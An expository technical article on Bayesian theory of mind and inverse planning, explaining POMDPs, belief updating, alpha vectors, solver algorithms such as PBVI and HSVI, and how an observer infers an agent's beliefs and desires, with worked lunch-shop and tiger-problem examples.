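# Bayesian theory of mind in partially observable settings, with legible action and teaching

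## An agent, an observer and what each can know

Bayesian theory of mind is a family of mathematical models of how one person infers what another believes and wants from their actions. The models were developed in cognitive science, and their account of action comes from planning theory, which studies how to choose a course of action step by step. Roboticists and planning researchers also use these models in reverse, to find actions that make a goal easy for an observer to recognize or help a learner pick up a skill.

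A woman (the agent) leaves her office at lunchtime and passes an open sandwich shop. She walks on to the corner, looks round it, turns back and buys her lunch at the sandwich shop. An onlooker (the observer) who knows that the noodle shop round the corner is shut today can infer that she would probably rather have had noodles, did not know the noodle shop was shut, and thought it likely enough to be open to be worth the walk. The observer cannot see any of this or be certain of it, since she may have been looking out for a friend. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built their experiments round a version of this scene with food trucks, and they point out that the thing that best explains the path is not in the scene.

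### The assumption of rationality

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who said that an individual has one if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because those states are used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach, then chose between photographs of possible solutions. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all her errors were on one problem. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this result alone could not distinguish a theory of mind from more ordinary explanations, for instance that Sarah was completing sequences she knew from her own life.

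Attributing a belief to someone doesn't predict what they will do without a rule that connects beliefs to actions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the usual rule. The observer treats the thing in question as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to the agent every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The woman has just walked past the sandwich shop, so she knows it is open, but she has not yet seen the noodle shop. On this account, a false belief needs a specific explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, she might wrongly believe a shop is open today because it was open on every previous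 Tuesday. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as circumstances require.

Something like this assumption shows up in the first year of life. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes experiments in which infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the straight path, although they had already seen the jump many times. Csibra and Gergely explain this by a principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality. They add that infants need no notion of belief for this, only the obstacle, the action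 and the end state as the infants themselves see them.

### Putting numbers on a choice

Dennett's recipe does not specify how confident the observer should be about the noodles. To work that out, researchers write the recipe as a probabilistic model with a few components. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as the dominant approach to formalising theory of mind so far. It also criticises them because each covers a particular agent in a particular task, and none is the general theory a person carries from one case to the next.

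A *probability distribution* gives each possibility a number, and the numbers add up to 1. As the woman passes the sandwich shop, her belief might be 0.7 that the noodle shop is open and 0.3 that it is shut.

*Expected utility* is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose noodles are worth 10 to her, a sandwich is worth 6, and walking between the sandwich shop and the corner subtracts 1 each way. Getting a sandwich at once is worth 6. Walking on is worth 10 − 1 = 9 if the noodle shop is open and 6 − 2 = 4 if it is shut and she comes back for a sandwich, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. She should walk on, and this holds whenever the noodle shop's probability of being open is above 0.4.

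It is easy to forget this averaging when writing such a model, and leaving it out leads to absurd predictions. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali but does not know which bar he has picked. Without averaging over Ali's possible choices, an ordinary probabilistic program predicts that they meet almost every time, because it lets Zoe choose her bar as if she knew his.

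*Softmax choice* allows for mistakes. An observer who assumed that people always take the best option could not explain even one mistake. The agent instead takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The exponential is positive even when the value is negative. The woman walks on with probability 0.82 when β = 1, 0.99 when β = 3, and 0.5 when β = 0.

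*Bayes' rule* runs the reasoning backwards, from what happened to what might have caused it:

P(cause | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | cause) × P(cause)

Suppose the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to prefer noodles, with the values above, or sandwiches, with the two values swapped, and assumes that in either case she gives the noodle shop a 0.7 chance of being open. A sandwich lover gets 10 by going straight in and at most 8 by walking to the corner and back, so with β = 1 she walks on with probability only 0.12. After seeing the agent walk on, the observer should raise the probability that she prefers noodles from 0.5 to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12), or about 0.87. Inferring goals, beliefs or other hidden causes by applying Bayes' rule to a model of planning is called *inverse planning*.

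### Many steps, and a world only partly in view

Lunch involved one real decision. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the standard tool is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
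- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards.

The next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, T represents the uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every stroke gives a reward of −1. In any MDP, the agent knows the current state, as the golfer knows where the ball is, and can be uncertain only about the future.

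A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) drops that condition. It is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), with two new parts:

- Ω is the set of percepts, the things the agent can perceive at one step. The POMDP literature calls them observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent gets percept o when action a has brought the world to state s′.

In the lunch scene, a state specifies where the woman is and whether the noodle shop is open. Walking changes only her position. Her percept gives no information about whether the shop is open until she reaches the corner, where she can see for certain. Percepts are often much less informative. In one example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a corridor has four squares, three of which look identical, and a step goes the wrong way one time in ten.

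The agent does not know the state, so it chooses actions based on its belief b, a probability distribution over S that it updates after each action and percept. The framework does not separate actions that gather information from other actions. For example, walking to the corner brings the woman closer to the noodles and lets her see whether there are any, and she weighs both effects in a single calculation.

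### Who cannot see what

A POMDP describes an agent who cannot see the whole world. The observer cannot see the agent's mind, and has to guess her belief b, her percepts and her reward function R. The observer's distribution over these possibilities is written μ. Because b is itself a distribution, μ is partly a distribution over distributions, which is one reason inference takes so much computation. The observer's problem can remain even when the agent sees everything. A chess player sees the whole board, for example, but her opponent still has to work out what she is planning.

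Sometimes the observer cannot see the actions either. If the woman goes behind a van parked at the corner and comes out a minute later, the observer does not know whether she looked down the side street or stopped to tie a shoelace. The observer then has to reconstruct the behaviour as well as interpret it. People can do this with far less evidence. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, start from the everyday fact that people who see a chewed-up pencil may guess that its owner is anxious, and people who see an open door may guess that someone left in a hurry, though they saw neither the chewing nor the leaving. An obstructed view also matters to an agent who wants to be understood, because the observer learns nothing from a gesture hidden behind the van. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware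 Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, treat this planning problem, in which the agent shapes what it conveys to an observer with a partial view.

The observer may also be ignorant about the world, in which case the agent's behaviour is evidence about it. If the woman goes round the corner and does not come back, an observer who cannot see down the side street can infer that some shop is open there and that she likes it better than the sandwich shop. Baker and colleagues' 2017 model allows the agent, the observer or both to have a partial view.

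### Goals in a maze the agent can see

The 2009 study tested inverse planning in the easiest case, where the agent sees everything and only its goal is unknown. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a small grid containing a wall and up to three marked goals. In the first experiment (16 participants, 99 stimuli), the film paused partway and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second (another 16), they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third (23 participants), they saw complete paths and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place.

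Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models, all based on softmax planning in an MDP. In one, the agent had a single fixed goal. In another, the goal could change along the way, and in a third, the agent could have a subgoal before the final one. The fourth was a simple heuristic based only on the latest move. The numbers are cross-validated correlations with people's average ratings.

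| Model | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the heuristic scores 0.96, almost matching the 0.97 above it, so the 0.97 alone is limited evidence for the model that scored it. The models agree on most paths and differ on those where the agent's earlier moves matter. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B and the alien walked round the wall anyway, people kept rating goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the alien's latest moves fitted both equally well. The planning models predicted this, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap, but the heuristic did not. This is decent evidence that people compare an action with the alternatives the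 agent passed up, though the samples were small and from one university, and the mazes were very simple. A model with changing goals fitted best in the first two experiments, and one with subgoals fitted best in the third.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model did best with β = 0.5, while the other models did best with β at 2.0 or more. The fixed-goal model's value was lower because it could account for detours only as noise.

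False beliefs cause the same trouble for any MDP model. The 2009 models assume that the agent perceives everything, which forces its beliefs to match the facts. As Baker and colleagues later wrote, such models "cannot represent beliefs that differ from the true world state". In the lunch example, the observer would have to assume the woman knows that the noodle shop is shut. Walking to the corner is then a detour that costs 2 whichever food she prefers. A noodle lover and a sandwich lover would each make that mistake with probability 0.12, so the observer learns nothing about her tastes and stays at 0.5 instead of reaching 0.87 as before. A model with changing goals could fit her path by supposing that she first wanted to reach the noodle shop and then wanted a sandwich, but the natural reading is that she wanted the same thing throughout and learned that the shop was shut. Csibra and Gergely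 had described the same limit in infants' reasoning, noting that an explanation that refers only to reality fails when someone acts on a false belief, and that keeping the assumption of rationality requires judging the action against the world as the agent believes it to be.

The 2009 paper identified POMDPs as the way to do this but warned that optimal planning in them is computationally intractable. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then modelled the attribution of beliefs and desires together. To build such a model, a researcher first specifies how the agent forms beliefs and uses them to plan. The researcher then inverts the model to infer beliefs and desires from actions, and compares the results with what people infer from the same behaviour. An agent that has a model of its observer can choose actions that make its goal easy to read, a property called legibility,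 and a teacher can choose demonstrations for what they will add to a learner's knowledge.

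## How an agent updates its beliefs and chooses actions

A POMDP model of an agent has two parts. One revises the agent's belief after each action and percept, and the other works out how good each course of action is at a given belief. These are separate calculations, although accounts of POMDPs often merge them because both use the probabilities T and O. They also need very different amounts of computation. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) notes that a robot can easily update a belief over a million states in real time, while finding the best actions exactly appears to be infeasible with more than a few dozen states.

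### Updating the belief

When an agent with belief b takes action a and gets percept o, its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the agent's predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the percept likely. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of the percept, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the agent's prediction as the prior, and rewards don't affect it. In the lunch scene, the woman's belief stays at 0.7 until she reaches the corner, where it changes to 1 or 0.

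The standard example with noisy observations is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward door gives +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door.

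With two states, a single number describes the belief, so let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. After the agent hears the tiger on the left, the update is

b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

This raises b from 0.5 to 0.85. Hearing the tiger on the left again raises it to 0.7225 / 0.745, or 0.970, while hearing it on the right would return it to 0.5. Each sound on the left multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, about 5.7, and each sound on the right divides them by the same amount. The order of the sounds therefore doesn't matter, so the agent only needs to know how many more it has heard on one side than on the other.

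The prediction step matters when actions change the state. In the four-square corridor from the same paper, steps can go the wrong way. The goal is the third square, which is the only one that looks different. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. If it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief in those squares becomes 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If it steps east again and still does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Not seeing the goal is also evidence, and it has made the agent fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

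Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has computed its belief correctly, no further detail about its past actions and percepts would help it, so it can forget everything except the belief. Remembering only the most probable state would not be enough. The tiger is probably on the left at both b = 0.51 and b = 0.99, but the agent should risk opening the right-hand door only at b = 0.99.

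A POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the reward for taking action a at belief b is the average Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). This average is the reward the agent should expect, because its beliefs come from a correct model of the world and so match the true probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues give this explanation because the definition seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state.

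### Why a plan's value is linear in the belief

A *policy tree* is a complete plan for a fixed number of steps. It gives a first action and then, for each percept that could follow, another policy tree for the steps that remain. Because the tree settles in advance what the agent will do in every case, its expected reward from a known starting state is just a number. The list of these numbers, one per state, is the plan's *alpha vector*. The agent doesn't know the state, so it averages:

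value of the plan at b = Σ_s b(s) α(s)

The value is linear in the belief b because b enters only as the weights in this average. With two states, the graph of the value is a straight line.

The tiger problem has three one-step plans. Each has a vector that lists its value when the tiger is on the left, then its value when the tiger is on the right: (−1, −1) for listening, (10, −100) for opening the right door, and (−100, 10) for opening the left door. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening either door is worth −45 at b = 0.5. Opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, which is greater than −1 when b is above 0.9, and by symmetry opening the left door is best when b is below 0.1. An agent that started at b = 0.5 and has one step left should therefore listen again after hearing the tiger on the left once (b = 0.85) but open the right door after hearing it there twice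 (b = 0.970).

The best value at any belief is the height of the highest line at that belief. Because the surface is made from the highest parts of finitely many straight lines, it is piecewise linear and bends only upwards, which makes it convex. Kaelbling and colleagues explain this shape intuitively. Near the middle, an agent is too uncertain to match its actions to the state, so it earns less than it would near either end. With one step left in the tiger problem, the best value is −1 at b = 0.5 and 10 at b = 0 or 1. Gathering information can be worthwhile when the expected rise in value is greater than the reward given up to get it. All of this relies on the reward being an average over states of the world, so the geometry can fail when an agent's reward depends on what an observer believes.

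### Backups build longer plans from shorter ones

A *backup* computes the alpha vector of a longer plan from the vectors of the shorter plans inside it. If the plan starts with action a and continues after each percept o with a plan whose vector is α_o, then

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Σ_o O(s′, a, o) α_o(s′)

The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that comes one step later. In the tiger problem without discounting, γ = 1.

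Take the two-step plan "listen, then open right if the sound came from the left, otherwise listen again". If the tiger is on the left, listening costs 1, the agent goes on to gain 10 with probability 0.85, and it pays for another listen with probability 0.15:

−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35

If the tiger is on the right, a misleading sound sends the agent to the wrong door with probability 0.15:

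−1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85

The conditional plan has the vector (7.35, −16.85), so its value at belief b is 24.2b − 16.85. Listening twice has the vector (−2, −2), so the conditional plan is better when b is above 0.614. At b = 0.5, the agent with two steps should listen twice and lose 2.

This backup does not include a belief update. Including one takes more steps but gives the same answer. At b = 0.7, the agent hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.64, and its belief becomes 0.595 / 0.64, or about 0.930. Opening right is then worth about 2.27. If the agent hears the tiger on the right, it listens again for −1. The plan's value is −1 + 0.64 × 2.27 + 0.36 × (−1) = 0.09. The vector gives 0.7 × 7.35 + 0.3 × (−16.85), which is also 0.09. Pineau and colleagues explain that the two calculations agree because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the percept and the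 expected value multiplies by it, so the two cancel. The value of a fixed plan is therefore linear in b, even though the belief update is not.

### Pruning the plans that are never best

With three actions, two percepts and three one-step plans to follow each percept, the tiger problem has 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans. Nine of them begin with listening, and these five are each best for some range of beliefs:

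| After a sound on the left | After a sound on the right | Vector | Range of b where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| open left | open left | (−101, 9) | 0 to 0.02 |
| listen | open left | (−16.85, 7.35) | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| listen | listen | (−2, −2) | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| open right | listen | (7.35, −16.85) | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| open right | open right | (9, −101) | 0.98 to 1 |

Listening once and then opening the door the sound did not come from has the vector (−7.5, −7.5), because it leads to the tiger 15% of the time. Listening twice is better at every belief. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that the best two-step policy never opens a door first, but at the extreme beliefs opening a door first can tie with listening first. Opening a door and then listening has the same vector as listening and then opening that door, which for the right-hand door is (9, −101). No other plan that opens a door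 first is best at any belief.

A vector can also be useless without any single vector beating it everywhere. Suppose the problem had a plan worth (0, −12). It would beat listening twice when the tiger is certainly on the left, and it would beat the conditional plan (7.35, −16.85) when the tiger is certainly on the right. Yet at every belief at least one of those two plans is better than it. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a chapter of a 2022 MIT Press textbook, gives the general test, a linear program. For a candidate α, it looks for the belief b and the number δ that

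maximise δ, subject to Σ_s b(s) α(s) ≥ Σ_s b(s) α′(s) + δ for every other vector α′

with b restricted to proper probability distributions. If the largest δ is negative, the candidate is never best and the solver can drop it. The chapter's own example, in which a carer decides whether to feed a baby, sing to it or ignore it, also has 27 two-step plans, and only two of them survive.

Pruning for the best value alone can discard plans that matter for inverse planning. A softmax agent sometimes takes an action that is not the best at its belief, and the observer needs the value of that action to judge how likely the mistake was. In the tiger problem with two steps left and b = 0.85, listening is worth 3.72 and opening right is worth −7.5. With β = 0.1, the agent still opens right about a quarter of the time. Pruning separately among the plans that start with each action keeps every action's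 value accurate.

### What changes with a longer horizon

With three steps left and b = 0.5, the agent should listen twice. If both sounds come from the same side, it should open the door on the other side. If they come from different sides, its belief returns to 0.5 and it should listen once more. This plan has an expected value of 2.72, so the game is now worth playing.

That value explains a change in behaviour in Kaelbling and colleagues' solution. With two or three steps left, the agent listens first whatever it believes, but with four or more left, there are beliefs at which it should open a door at once. Opening a door resets the problem. If only one or two steps remain after the reset, the agent can do no better than listen and take the penalty, so it has no reason to open a door early. If three steps remain after the reset, the new game is worth 2.72. An agent certain that the tiger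 is on the left then gets 10 + 2.72 = 12.72 by opening right immediately, and only 7 by listening first.

For a discounted version with a long horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of the solution stayed the same from 56 steps to 105, where successive values became numerically indistinguishable in their computation. Under the resulting policy, an agent whose belief starts at 0.5 keeps listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door. The agent can follow this rule with a simple count and no explicit belief, and an observer who knows the rule can infer from an opened door what the agent heard. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required difference rose from two sounds to five. The agent acts at a similar belief in both cases, 0.970 at 85% accuracy and 0.957 at 65%, but takes much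 longer to reach it at the lower accuracy.

Many POMDPs do not have such a compact solution. Over an infinite horizon, the optimal value function can have infinitely many linear pieces, and for some problems no plan with finitely many memory states is optimal.

### Choosing a solver

*Exact methods* find the best value for every possible belief. The simplest one generates every combination of a first action with a kept plan for each percept, then prunes. Each step produces |A| × |V|^|Ω| candidate vectors, where |V| is the number kept from the previous step. In the tiger problem, the five vectors kept above lead to 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for three steps, compared with 2,187 three-step trees without pruning. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of percepts. Tiger-Grid, a common benchmark, has only 36 states and 5 actions but 17 percepts. If five vectors were kept after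 one step there, the next would produce about 3.8 trillion candidates.

More efficient exact methods avoid generating most of these trees. For each possible first action, Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm starts with a single useful tree and uses linear programs to search for a belief at which replacing one subtree would improve on every tree found so far. Such a belief, called a witness, shows that the set is incomplete. The algorithm adds the best tree for that belief and repeats until no witness remains. It was faster in practice than earlier methods, but Kaelbling and colleagues still found it impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 percepts.

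At the other extreme, *QMDP* plans as if the agent will know the state for certain after its next step, according to *Offline Belief State Planning*, another chapter of the same textbook. It therefore takes about as much computation as solving an ordinary MDP, and the values it gives are never too low, but it doesn't properly account for the value of information. Suppose the tiger agent could also stand still, with no penalty but without hearing anything. With two steps left and b = 0.5, QMDP values standing still at 10 and listening at 9, because it assumes that either action will reveal the tiger's position. An agent that planned this way at every step would stand still forever. This is a serious defect in a model of people, who often look before they act. The chapter's example is a driver glancing over a shoulder before changing lanes.

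*Grid methods* store the best value at regularly spaced beliefs and interpolate between them. They are easy to write, but the grid grows quickly with the number of states. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid needs 11 points for two states, 92,378 for ten, and more than three billion for the 36 states of Tiger-Grid. Pineau and colleagues add that grid methods ignore the convexity of the value function and that a regular grid places many of its points at beliefs the agent rarely has.

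*Point-based methods* also choose a limited set of beliefs, but they store an alpha vector at each one. A single vector gives a value for every belief, so a backup at one point can improve the estimate at its neighbours too. Pineau and colleagues' *point-based value iteration* (PBVI), which dates from 2003, does this in three steps at each chosen belief b:

1. For each action and percept, pick the existing vector that would be best after that percept.
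2. Combine those vectors with the action's immediate reward to get one new vector per action.
3. Keep only the new vector with the highest value at b.

In the tiger problem, suppose the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left is b = 0.85. If it listens and hears a sound on the left, b rises to 0.970, where opening the right door is best. If it hears a sound on the right, b falls to 0.5, where listening again is best. One backup at b = 0.85 therefore finds this plan's vector, (7.35, −16.85), which gives its expected value when the tiger is on the left and on the right, without building the other 26 two-step plans. Each chosen belief contributes at most one vector, so the number of vectors never exceeds the number of chosen beliefs.

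The drawback is that the result depends on which beliefs the solver uses. If it backs up only b = 0.5, it never keeps a vector for opening a door, because opening one at that belief is worth −45, and the resulting policy is to listen forever. PBVI therefore starts from the agent's initial belief and adds beliefs that the agent could reach. Pineau and colleagues tried five strategies for selecting these beliefs, and the most successful adds the belief expected to reduce a bound on the error the most.

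They also prove that the error over any horizon is at most (R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)², where δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen one, measured by summing the absolute differences over states. This guarantee is weak. For the tiger problem with 11 evenly spaced beliefs and γ = 0.95, the bound is 4,400, although no policy can earn more than 200 in total discounted reward. The bound is more useful for deciding where to add beliefs than for judging how good a solution is.

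*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) addresses this by keeping both a lower and an upper bound on the best value. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes the algorithm, which they first presented in 2004. The lower bound is a set of alpha vectors that starts with the guaranteed return from repeating one action forever. The upper bound starts with the values the agent would get if it could see the state. For the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, the lower bound starts at −20, the return from always listening, and the upper bound starts at 200, the return from always opening the correct door.

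Each search begins at the initial belief and follows one path forward. At every belief, HSVI takes the action with the highest upper bound, then the percept whose resulting belief contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. The search stops when the gap is small enough for that depth, and HSVI updates both bounds on the way back. Smith and Simmons explain that choosing optimistically, by the upper bound, is necessary because further updates will lower a poor action's upper bound until another action has a higher one. If the algorithm chose by the lower bound, further updates could only raise that bound, and it might never discover the mistake. When the gap at the initial belief falls below a chosen ε, the policy's value is within ε of the optimal value.

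They compared HSVI with PBVI by the time each took to reach the same quality of solution.

| Problem | States | PBVI (seconds) | HSVI (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-Grid | 36 | 3,448 | 1,053 |
| Hallway | 61 | 100–200 | 163 |
| Hallway2 | 93 | 360 | 181 |
| Tag | 870 | 180,880 | 39 |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 map | 257 | about 2,000 | 23 |

The comparison is rough, since the two algorithms ran on different machines and Smith and Simmons read some of the PBVI times off published plots, but the advantage on Tag is far too large to be explained by this. HSVI also produced a policy for a problem with 12,545 states, but on the larger problems its upper and lower bounds were still apart when the runs ended, so the guarantee was loose. Smith and Simmons later made HSVI more than a hundred times faster in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012), partly by starting from tighter bounds and avoiding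 linear programs. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) reports that upper bounds are still often loose in practice, and that better initial ones significantly speed up SARSOP, a leading solver of the same kind.

HSVI concentrates on actions that might be the best and may leave the values of clearly inferior ones imprecise. This is a drawback for inverse planning, because a softmax model of the agent uses those values too.

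*Online sampling* plans while the agent acts, and only for the agent's current belief. A planner such as POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) draws possible states from the belief, simulates what could happen from each, and picks the action with the best average result. After the next percept, it updates the belief and plans again. It can handle very large state spaces because it needs only a simulator and never lists all the states. However, its values contain sampling error, which is most dangerous when the bad outcome is rare. Opening the right door at b = 0.970 has an expected value of 6.7, but a planner that drew only ten states would have about a 74% chance of never drawing the tiger on the right, and would then value the action at 10. An observer also generally has to rerun an online planner for each belief they consider, whereas a set of alpha vectors gives the agent's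 value at any belief.

### How hard the problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite number of steps under partial observability is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Under full observability, the same problem takes only polynomial time. With no percepts it is NP-complete, so if PSPACE is larger than NP, as is widely believed, planning is harder with some percepts than with none. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that even after unlimited precomputation, an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory as it acts.

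The result for finite horizons assumes unary notation, in which a horizon of 50 takes up 50 symbols. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, report that, to their knowledge, the complexity is still unknown when the horizon is written in binary. They study an agent that has no probabilities for its starting state and must do as well as possible from the worst one. It must keep a separate belief for each possible start and, unlike an ordinary POMDP agent, may need to choose randomly between plans. They prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

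Guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy is also hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. The solvers above either lack such guarantees or may run for a very long time. HSVI has a guarantee, but on the tiger problem with γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the proven upper bound on its number of updates is more than 10^84, although in practice it finishes far sooner.

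No algorithm can compute the exact best value for every infinite-horizon POMDP, with or without discounting. Discounting makes approximation possible because later rewards shrink towards nothing. With γ = 0.95, rewards after the first 200 steps of the tiger problem change the value by less than 0.1. Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard result that no algorithm can always approximate the highest probability of ever reaching a goal to within one third. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts HSVI to this kind of goal and proves that its bounds are correct, but no method can guarantee that the bounds will meet on every problem.

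Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a class of problems to which this result does not apply. In these problems, an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and percept, so it never loses track of the state once it knows it. They prove that an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a goal in any such problem as closely as desired. The tiger problem belongs to this class if the game ends when a door opens, but the version with resets does not, because the agent cannot tell where the tiger is after a reset. The lunch scene also belongs, since walking to the corner never changes whether the noodle shop is open.

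## How an observer works back from actions to beliefs and desires

An observer who can work out how a POMDP agent would act from any belief can use Bayes' rule to infer which beliefs and rewards best explain what the agent did. If the observer already knows that the woman gives the noodle shop a 0.7 chance of being open, the observer only has to infer her taste. Usually the observer knows neither and has to infer both from the same few steps.

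### The posterior and its factors

In the 2017 model of Baker and colleagues, the agent starts with belief b₀, gets percept o, updates its belief to b₁ and takes action a. The reward function R stands for its desires, and s is the situation, meaning the state of the world and the agent's place in it. The observer's distribution after seeing the action is

μ(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s)

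It is easiest to read the factors from right to left, in the order in which the events happen.

- P(b₀, R, s) is the prior. It says which combinations of starting belief, desires and situation the observer found plausible beforehand.
- P(o | s) is the probability of the percept given the situation. In the food-truck scenes, the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, so its position and the walls largely settle the percept. The 2011 version of the model adds a small probability that the agent fails to notice something in plain view.
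- P(b₁ | o, b₀) is the belief update. It equals 1 for the belief that Bayes' rule gives and 0 for every other, so a starting belief and a series of percepts fix all the later beliefs.
- P(a | b₁, R) is the softmax probability of the action, computed from the POMDP's values. Baker and colleagues fitted β to the judgements of people watching, so it measures how many mistakes observers expect of an agent.

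The true situation s affects the action only through what the agent perceives, so it does not appear in the last of these factors. This is how the model allows for false beliefs.

In the lunch scene, suppose the woman prefers either noodles or sandwiches, and thinks the noodle shop has either a 0.7 or a 0.2 chance of being open. The observer gives the four combinations of preference and belief equal probability. Suppose also that β = 1 and that the observer sees her walk on past the sandwich shop.

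| She prefers | Her belief that the noodle shop is open | Probability of walking on | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| noodles | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| noodles | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| sandwiches | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| sandwiches | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The observer should assign probability 0.82 to her preferring noodles and 0.71 to her having started with the more hopeful belief. These two conclusions depend on each other. The hopeful belief has probability 0.75 if she prefers noodles, but stays at 0.5 if she prefers sandwiches. A sandwich lover would come back whatever she found round the corner, so her walk gives no evidence about what she expected to find.

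Baker and colleagues use "joint inference" to refer to this dependence. They claim that people represent combinations of beliefs and desires, but leave open how people do the calculation. For example, someone might first guess the desires from the whole path, then use them to work out the starting belief.

### From one action to a whole path

For a longer path, the procedure is:

1. List candidate initial beliefs and candidate reward functions, and give each pair a prior probability.
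2. Solve a POMDP for each reward function.
3. Starting from each candidate belief, update the belief along the path using the percepts the agent would have had.
4. At each step, compute the softmax probability of the action the agent took, and multiply these probabilities together for each candidate.
5. Multiply each product by the candidate's prior, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

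In Baker and colleagues' 2011 model, the reward for eating at each of three trucks could take seven values from −20 to 100, which makes 343 reward functions. The agent knew its own position and could be unsure only about the far parking spot, which held one of two trucks or nothing. A grid over beliefs about these three possibilities, with seven points along each side, has 28 beliefs, so the observer would have 9,604 pairs of reward function and belief to score. The observer still has only 343 planning problems to solve, because for each reward function, one set of alpha vectors gives the agent's values at every belief. The model's point estimates are averages over the posterior, such as the expected reward for each truck.

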